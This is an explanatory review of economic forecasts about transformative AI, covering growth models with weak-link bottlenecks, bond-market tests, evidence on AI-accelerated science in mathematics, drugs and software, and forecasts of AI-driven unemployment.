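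AI that does research might make growth accelerate. Suppose every 1 percent increase in ideas leads to r percent more research effort, because better AI does more research and a richer economy can pay for more of it. Growth in ideas then accelerates if λ × r is larger than 1 − φ and slows if it is smaller. With Jones and Tonetti's values, r has to exceed 3 for growth to accelerate. If r were 2, growth would slow year by year, but if it were 4, growth would keep rising and the equation would have output become infinite at a finite date. Long before then, the economy would reach some physical limit that the equation leaves out.

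Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, connects this feedback to history. For thousands of years, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth sped up. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, since a richer economy can build as many AI workers as it can afford. Davidson thought explosive growth this century was plausible but far from certain.

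Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) reviews the theory and distinguishes models in which capital can multiply itself from those in which it can also improve itself. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) considers nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

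Korinek and Suh's 18 percent comes from a model in which tasks differ in how much computing they require, and AI takes over harder tasks as computing grows. In their main scenario, AI can do every task within 20 years, and output then doubles about every four years. In a more aggressive scenario, AI reaches that point in five years. In the "business as usual" scenario, tasks have no maximum difficulty, so AI never becomes able to do them all. People keep their jobs in the model but earn far less, because employers won't pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same task.

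GATE, the Epoch AI model, combines AI development, automation and growth in one simulation. Under its default settings, world output reaches a growth rate of 30 percent by 2035, according to Cunningham. Growth accelerates well before full automation. Cunningham records growth above 20 percent with 30 percent of tasks automated, and also 12 percent with 40 percent automated, presumably from different settings. The model assumes a planner who invests whatever would make households best off over their lifetimes. That planner would have put about $25 trillion into AI in 2025, more than a fifth of world output, while actual investment was far lower. GATE's dates are therefore better read as how soon an economy could reach these growth rates if investors were sure of the returns.

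### An economy of weak links

Jones and Tonetti accept that automated research can feed on itself. Their reply is that production needs many different tasks, and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. They call the scarce tasks weak links. Their production function is, in simplified form,

Y = [sum of a × X^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, X is how much of a task gets done, and a is the task's weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and an infinite amount of one still leaves output finite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour in general, which is a related quantity but not the same one.

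Suppose one task accounts for 10 percent of costs, and AI makes it almost free while the amount of everything else stays the same. With σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to Y = 1/(0.1/x + 0.9), where x is the amount of that task done as a multiple of the original amount.

| Amount of the cheap task | Rise in output, σ = 0.3 | Rise in output, σ = 0.5 | Rise in output, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 3.6% | 5.3% | 7.2% |
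| 10 times | 4.6% | 9.9% | 26% |
| 1,000 times | 4.6% | 11.1% | 100% |
| Unlimited | 4.6% | 11.1% | unlimited |

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, nearly all the benefit of raising productivity in one task comes from the first tenfold increase. Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to software, which is about 2 percent of US GDP. Infinite software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, output would rise by only 18 percent at σ = 0.3.

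These results look small partly because the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if people who no longer did cognitive work would stay idle. If the freed resources moved into the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, output in those tasks would rise by half and the total gain would be nearly 80 percent. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, and the accountant may never be as productive in the new job, so the true figure would lie between the original results and 80 percent. But even an 80 percent gain would happen only once, and explosive growth would produce more than that every three years.

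Jones's favourite example is computers. He carries 100 million times more transistors in his pocket than he could have in the early 1970s, yet information technology accounts for less than 5 percent of the economy because its price fell so fast. He adds that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He also thinks weak links could cause AI's harms to arrive before its benefits. An economy gains little until AI has strengthened most of the links, but one person could do great damage by using AI to break a single link, such as the financial system.

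### Dates and gains

To turn this into a forecast, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had been taking over tasks. They had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 2 percent of the tasks that people still did.

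The main benefit of automating a task came afterwards, because machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its later TFP growth.

They then simulated two futures. In one, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

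| | Past pattern continues | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The faster simulation begins with growth at twice the actual American rate, so its dates are not direct predictions for today's economy. The figures have also changed between versions. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put output 4 percent above trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060. By March, the 2060 figure had fallen to 13 percent. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the computer-like future reaches 13 percent.

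Jones and Tonetti warn that the ChatGPT estimates are the least secure part of their work. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. That would make both their historical finding and the basis for the forecast much weaker.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a single number in their model:

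Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × [θL + θK × s/(1 − s)]

Here θL and θK are the percentages by which people and machines get better at their tasks when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, and s is capital's long-run share of income. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1. With θL = 0.5, θK = 4.13 and s = 0.36, Φ is about 0.95 for the continuation of the past. It is about 2 for the computer-like future.

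A Φ of 0.95 does little to refute the optimists, since it implies growth of 19 percent a year in the very long run, although the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly. The value is also fragile. The March draft gives s as 0.36, but its formula, 1/(3.46 × 0.7), gives about 0.41, which raises Φ to about 1.1 and makes growth explode. The January version also had Φ above 1. Whether Φ exceeds 1 matters little for the next few decades, because the weak links keep acceleration slow, but the uncertainty means that nobody can cite the model as evidence that an explosion will never happen.

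The model also leaves open whether people will always have some essential task, and Jones and Tonetti try three possibilities. If machines can never do the last few percent of tasks, growth eventually drops to about 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the third case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If AI continues the past pattern, the three paths look the same for 75 years, so GDP figures from that period could not show which path the economy was on.

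### When the remaining bottlenecks aren't human

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, accepts the model but rejects the dates. The author argues that a low σ slows growth only while people do the scarce tasks, because people improve slowly. If robots could do those tasks, firms could build more robots, and a low σ would no longer limit growth to the pace of human improvement. The author expects robots to match typical human workers at general labour around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

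Jones and Tonetti would agree that full automation leads to explosive growth, since it does in their own model. Korinek and Suh also assume that tasks substitute poorly for one another, and still get 18 percent. So the two camps mostly disagree about when, and whether, machines will be able to do the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti think that for at least several decades people will still do work such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom.

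Bayesian Investor's case for 2030 rests largely on how fast AI has improved at computer tasks and on the claim that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. Robots have begun to show dexterity in laboratories, but that is a long way from working unsupervised in homes. The historical case for slow automation isn't conclusive either, because it averages over decades in which no machine could learn many different jobs. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

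Removing the human bottleneck might expose others. Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and some experiments take time however clever the researcher is. But there is no reason to expect growth under these limits to match the past century's 2 percent a year.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to how the model treats innovation. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would direct their research at whatever task was holding them back, because that would be most profitable. The model also has one stock of ideas, so AI can't improve AI faster than it improves tractors. Coey suggests adding digital workers that firms can accumulate separately, and allowing AI to change λ and φ, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Each change would probably speed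 up growth. But as Coey admits, suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and nobody can tell from the list how many years they would take off the forecast.

### Evidence from software and AI research

Software is currently the best place to look for both forces, because programmers have adopted AI faster than most professions and AI companies need software to build their next AI systems.

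Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table shows output after adopting all three kinds.

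| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the gain disappears before anyone can use the software. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human work at later stages, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy.

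The agreement gives some support to the bottleneck argument, but it is less exact than it looks. The estimate assumes that developers put the same effort into each later stage as before, but developers who spend less time writing code have more time to review it. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work done, because AI may simply write longer programs. A release can contain one small correction or a year of new features, so a 30 percent rise in releases could reflect a larger or smaller rise in useful software.

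Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at what reached users, by tracking new applications in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new apps appeared overall from mid-2025, although SourceForge saw little change. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which is where AI laboratories would see much of the benefit.

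The bottleneck may also move. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a tool affects final output more if it helps at a later stage, where fewer human steps remain. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 percent and releases by 10 percent, while agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741 percent and releases by 20 percent. If AI becomes reliable enough to review its own changes, the 30 percent figure will be out of date.

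For explosive growth, the more important question is how much AI speeds up AI research. This feedback is often called recursive self-improvement, and Tom Cunningham and eight other economists model it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They don't use the term technically, because some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate. They break the loop into separate effects and ask whether the combined effect is strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note on the paper, two of the nine economists say the most uncertain link is how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

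An acceleration could start and then fade. Laboratories might run short of data or computing power, or AI might become very good at research on algorithms without improving much at anything else. Cunningham and his co-authors don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their numerical estimates are rough and preliminary, so the paper offers a way to organise the evidence rather than a forecast. AI companies hold most of the relevant information, so the paper also lists data they could release to narrow the uncertainty.

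METR has tried to measure part of the loop directly. Programmers compete publicly to train a small language model, NanoGPT, in as little time as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement takes people about 16 hours and costs about $2,500. METR gave six AI models the same job, starting from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 of computing power each. AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The test is hard because the starting point was already highly optimised, but it is easier than most research at the big laboratories because a small model is cheap to experiment on.

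### The interest-rate test

Bond markets offer a way to check these forecasts without modeling AI. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that expecting either explosive growth or extinction should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). They later developed the argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save, and would like to borrow and spend some of that future income now. People who expect to be dead have even less reason to save. In both cases fewer people lend and more want to borrow, so interest rates rise. In the standard model,

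r = ρ + γ × g + m

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, m is the yearly chance of extinction, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent. Certain growth of 30 percent would give 31 percent, and a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction would turn the original 3 percent into 8.

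Real long-term rates were far below such levels when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published. They concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy, for good or ill, within about thirty years. They also found that, across countries, long-term real rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth, as the theory predicts.

The test is much weaker against the view that such an outcome is possible but unlikely. A bond that pays out in thirty years is worth almost nothing to an owner who will by then be either dead or hundreds of times richer. A 10 percent chance of that lowers the bond's price by about 10 percent, which adds only 0.35 percentage points to its yearly yield. A 30 percent chance adds 1.2 points. Yields often move by a third of a point for ordinary reasons, so we can't use bond prices to tell a 10 percent chance from none. They are better evidence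 against the view that explosive growth is almost certain to come soon.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi instead looked at how American bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, which largely avoids having to explain the level of interest rates. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard economic model, this means that investors came to expect slower consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. That would be a strange response to impressive new AI models, unless investors had expected even more from them. The sample contains few releases, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks.

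Yields may not reflect beliefs about AI at all. Central banks and government borrowing also affect them, and companies that borrow heavily to build data centres can push rates up even if no one expects explosive growth. In the standard model, everyone also shares in the gains. But in Korinek and Suh's scenario, output soars while wages collapse, and workers who feared that would save more, which pushes rates down. That saving could hide higher growth expectations among investors.

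Traders who disagree with the market also have only a weak incentive to correct it. An investor who expects extinction can profit only by borrowing money and spending it beforehand, and few lenders offer thirty-year loans for that purpose. An investor who expects explosive growth can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for years before other investors agree. Buying shares in AI companies is a simpler bet on the same belief, so such an investor may never trade bonds.

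## The forecast that AI will speed up science

In these models, growth becomes explosive only if AI produces new ideas much faster than people have. Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast of such a speedup, for biology and medicine, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In a passage quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biologists' progress into 5 to 10 years, which would require research to go about ten times faster.

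The forecast's 5 to 10 years begin only once what Amodei calls "powerful AI" exists. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away but might also be considerably further off.

### Amodei's premises

He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. The computers that trained it could then run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

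He doesn't conclude that science would go millions of times faster. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compares intelligence to the pilots of an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it runs out of planes. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists five limits that he thinks would hold back even very intelligent systems:

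- Experiments take time, since cells and animals grow at their own pace.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex to predict, however clever the researcher.
- People may resist changes, or the law may require their involvement.
- Nothing can get around the laws of physics.

Amodei expects all but the last of these limits to loosen over time, because intelligent systems can look for ways around them. They could, for example, design experiments that yield more information or replace some animal tests with better laboratory models. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, since the other limits will still apply.

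His argument for a tenfold speed-up in biology starts from the observation that a small number of researchers made most of the great advances, often several each. He infers that skill limits the rate of discovery, so a large supply of skill would raise it. This inference is reasonable but not secure, because successful scientists also attract money, equipment and good students, and AI systems would not automatically have more of those.

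### Clinical trials

As a made-up example, suppose a new drug takes five years of research and seven years of trials and approval. If AI made the research instant, the drug would arrive in seven years instead of twelve, only 1.7 times faster. AI could still increase the number of drugs tenfold by working on many at once. But the extra drugs would start reaching patients in year eight, so most of the benefit would fall outside Amodei's 5 to 10 years unless trials also became shorter.

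*Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* makes a similar objection using AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It models the productivity of science as four stages multiplied together, and argues that slow experiments and trials limit what AlphaFold can add. The conclusion is plausible, but the formula doesn't support it, because doubling any one of the four numbers doubles the result, however low the others are. Modeling a bottleneck requires a formula closer to Jones and Tonetti's weak links.

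Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly better than the alternatives, so researchers need many patients to detect the difference. Regulators did clear the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year, but the virus was spreading so widely that a trial could show within months who had caught it. A treatment meant to prevent dementia or slow ageing takes years to show a benefit, even if it works very well. He suggests that the compressed century could double life expectancy to about 150, which nobody could confirm in a decade.

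### More papers and narrower research

In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) accept that AI may help individual scientists but question whether science as a whole would benefit. Their main worry is what they call the production-progress paradox, in which the number of papers has grown exponentially without matching growth in progress. Universities and funders reward publication, so a tool that makes papers easier to write could widen the gap. AI could also spread mistakes. In a systematic review, they identified over 600 papers affected by errors in the use of machine learning.

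This objection is strong against anyone who counts papers as progress, but weaker against Amodei, who forecasts cures and major discoveries. He would still have to explain why scientists, who already struggle to evaluate the papers they have, would recognise the best of ten times as many.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study so far of AI's effect on research. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers used a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract, and identified 310,957 (0.75 percent) that used AI. The model's classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

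Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 for the others. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but this doesn't rule out that ambitious or well-funded scientists were more likely to adopt AI.

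To measure breadth, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then compared how widely the points spread in batches of papers that used AI and batches that didn't. The spread was 4.63 percent smaller at the median for the AI batches, and the pattern held in over 70 percent of more than two hundred subfields. Follow-on engagement between scientists was also 22 percent lower for AI research. Of the explanations they tested, the availability of data mattered most, with scientists using AI where data was plentiful.

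Hao and colleagues describe this as a contraction of science, but the comparison can't establish that, because a narrow set of AI papers doesn't make the rest of science narrower unless scientists abandon other topics to write them. Most of the papers also used older methods such as image classifiers, although early results for generative AI look similar. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reviews this evidence and calls the net effect on scientific creativity theoretically ambiguous, since AI could improve the search near existing knowledge while discouraging more distant exploration. If AI keeps drawing scientists towards data-rich fields, the limit that Amodei expects to loosen may last longest in areas where little is known.

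### Mathematics

The strongest evidence that AI can make discoveries comes from mathematics, where research needs no laboratory and a computer can check the result. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that checks whether each step follows from the ones before. A person must still confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the theorem in the paper.

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians gave AI developers a week to solve ten problems from the mathematicians' unpublished research. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, OpenAI's chief scientist withdrew one claimed solution but still thought an internal model had probably solved at least five problems. OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least a couple of the ten had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them.

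On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. Within a day it withdrew three because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on its argument, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 are the minimum number of papers that needed correction, because nobody could have read hundreds of research papers so quickly.

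About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but worries about the majority that no computer has checked. Even when a result has a Lean proof, that proof may differ from the one in the paper. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that its Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but not the one in the paper.

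The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that each result took roughly three hours of heavy computing on average. If each of the 372 groups of results answers one problem, the model solved about 9 percent, an extraordinary success rate for open questions, provided the proofs hold up. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were, and Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the failures too.

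Critics also question how original the results are. In August, OpenAI announced ten advances that cost about $2,000 in total to compute. According to experts interviewed for Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions, using an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. The other combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019 to answer an old question about groups, a basic structure in algebra.

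The missing citations matter for credit, but a theorem can be new even if it is assembled from old ideas. The forecast depends more on how many such combinations remain. If AI mostly connects existing ideas, discoveries may come quickly at first and slow down once it has made the easy connections, as in the idea-production equation when φ is negative.

Mathematics is also the field least affected by Amodei's limits. A proof doesn't need cells to grow or patients to enrol, so fast progress there supports his premise about expert systems but is weak evidence of how quickly the other limits would loosen. Human attention is the one limit that does apply, and it has already begun to matter. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his own favourite problems. Results that no mathematician understands are close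 to what Kapoor and Narayanan mean by production without progress. However, people may learn to read them later, and other AI systems could build on them in the meantime.

### Research without an automatic check

Most scientific questions have no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested AI agents on two such questions, taken from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of access to the model and additional computing for experiments. The agents had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and the original researchers graded it.

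Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents did all the programming without help and proposed hypotheses much like the original researchers'. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Within ten hours, both agents had given up their most ambitious aims. They asked other AI tools to review their drafts dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

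Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases are unlikely to explain scores so low. Stronger models have appeared since, so the result describes AI in mid-2026 rather than a lasting limit. It does show that AI can do the technical part of a project well and still lack the judgement to notice that the project has gone wrong.

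Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues don't consider this good evidence, since developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

### Drugs and enzymes

Biology has produced fewer results, and they take longer to check. Zuojun Xu, Feng Ren and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature Medicine* on rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a randomised trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial mainly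 tested safety, and each group had fewer than twenty patients, so the ranges of uncertainty overlap. The result is encouraging, but it concerns only one drug, and larger trials could still overturn it.

The timing bears on Amodei's forecast. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to a candidate molecule, which is fast. The results of this mid-stage trial took almost four more years.

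Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has gone further. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two late-stage trials. But its designers relied heavily on physics simulations, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase of trials, better than the usual rate. In the second phase, the first serious test of whether a drug works, about 40 percent passed, much the same as for other drugs. That sample was small, but it suggests that AI had become better at finding safe molecules than at finding effective ones.

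In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new system of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), 949 agent sessions searched 1.94 billion groups of proteins in 21.5 hours. One agent found a row of repeated DNA next to the gene for an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave only high-level direction.

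Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished findings with Claude while using it for work. He raises the possibility in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that Anthropic trained later models on those findings, but says that he can't be sure and that coincidences happen. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations and says it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

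His evidence that people found the enzymes first is good, since another researcher in the field confirms that the two of them discussed the enzymes for years. It is still unclear whether Claude found them independently. If it did, it repeated in a day a search that Anthropic says would take an experienced scientist weeks or months. But nobody knows what the enzymes do, and finding out requires laboratory work, which the quick search did not shorten. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told Scripps News that the results don't demonstrate gene editing (*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

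### The materials-laboratory paper

For about six months, forecasters had what looked like much better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, described 1,018 scientists at a large American company. The company had supposedly given randomly chosen teams an AI tool for designing materials. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and created 17 percent more product prototypes. The MIT economist David Autor praised the paper publicly, and newspapers covered it before any journal had reviewed it.

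In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. It said it spoke out partly because the unpublished paper was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science. Those projections had lacked a large randomised study in a real laboratory that followed ideas all the way to products, and the paper had seemed to provide one. Forecasts can no longer rely on its 44 percent figure, and no study of comparable design has replaced it, but this doesn't show that AI has no such effect.

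### Measuring faster science

Counts of papers, patents, citations or candidate molecules can't settle the dispute, since AI could raise all of them without anyone learning much more. Researchers could get better evidence by tracking whether ideas prove correct or useful, and comparing the rate with the rate before AI.

For medicine, the earliest useful sign would be a higher success rate in phase 2 trials. If AI is better than people at working out how diseases work, clearly more than 40 percent of its drugs should pass. The time from choosing a target to approval would show whether trials are getting shorter, and the number of approved drugs that work in a new way would show whether discovery is faster. American regulators approve around fifty new drugs a year. A tenfold increase would be obvious, but many of the additional drugs could be minor variations on old ones.

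In mathematics, outside experts could choose a list of open problems in advance and have every attempt published, including the failures. They could record how many proofs hold up when checked, how long the checking takes, and whether other mathematicians use the results. Researchers could strengthen Kirgis and colleagues' test by repeating it with newer models and many more papers, and by mixing in human work so that the graders don't know which is which.

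To find out whether AI narrows science, researchers would need to apply Hao and colleagues' measure to whole fields before and after they adopted AI. A field that kept its old topics and added AI papers would not have narrowed, even if the new papers were all alike.

The final test of Amodei's forecast is whether people live longer and suffer less from disease. Life expectancy and disease rates change slowly and for many reasons, including diet, smoking and access to care, so even a tenfold acceleration in research might take years to affect them noticeably.

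## The forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment

In May 2025, seven months after he predicted a compressed century of medicine, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The five years end in May 2030, and he gave no probability. He also described a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". He presumably meant 20 percent of the labour force, since about 40 percent of American adults already have no job.

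Amodei's emphasis has shifted during 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. In January he called AI a general substitute for human labour that could create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. In May he was more hopeful, arguing that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. In June he said lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

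### The forecasts in numbers of workers

The US labour force has about 170 million people. The table converts Amodei's forecast and two others into numbers of unemployed people. It applies those two others to the June 2026 unemployment rate.

| | Unemployment rate | People unemployed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 4.2% | 7 million | June 2026 |
| Goldman Sachs | about 4.7% | 8 million | while workers adjust to AI |
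| Acemoglu, worst case | about 12.6% | 21 million | within ten years |
| Amodei, low end | 10% | 17 million | by May 2030 |
| Amodei, high end | 20% | 34 million | by May 2030 |

In August 2025 Goldman Sachs expected AI to raise unemployment by about half a percentage point during the transition, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. Its economist Joseph Briggs has since estimated that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. That would be about 14 million people. The two figures are compatible because displaced workers lose their jobs at different times and most find other work.

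Acemoglu's figure comes from a television interview in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit, he said that US unemployment could triple over the next decade if AI adoption continues on its present path and neither government nor business responds. He called this a worst case and thinks taxes and better-designed AI could prevent it.

Surprisingly, the economist with the lowest productivity forecast has a worst case for unemployment within Amodei's range. In his productivity forecast, AI saves 27 percent of the labour on tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP, which frees only about 1.2 percent of all work. That alone could not raise unemployment by 8 points, so his worst case must involve firms using AI much more widely.

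### How automation leads to unemployment

When AI takes over a task, a firm needs fewer hours of human work to produce the same amount. According to Axios, Amodei and others expect firms to first stop creating new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace existing staff with AI agents. Goldman Sachs also expects AI to displace workers, but at most one in eleven.

Lower costs can offset some of the loss, because customers buy more when prices fall. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work in some service, so each person produces ten times as much and the price falls by 90 percent. Everybody keeps their job if customers buy ten times as much, but 70 percent of the jobs disappear if they buy only three times as much. Amodei's hopeful remark in May therefore depends on very large growth in demand and on AI never becoming able to do the remaining 10 percent of the work. The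 second condition may explain why he sounded so different a month later.

Customers who don't want more of that service can spend the money they save on something else, which creates jobs there. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) complains that people who predict both very rapid growth and mass unemployment don't explain what the extra output would be used for. Amodei's scenario of 10 percent growth and 20 percent unemployment requires most of the extra spending to go to things AI can produce with few people.

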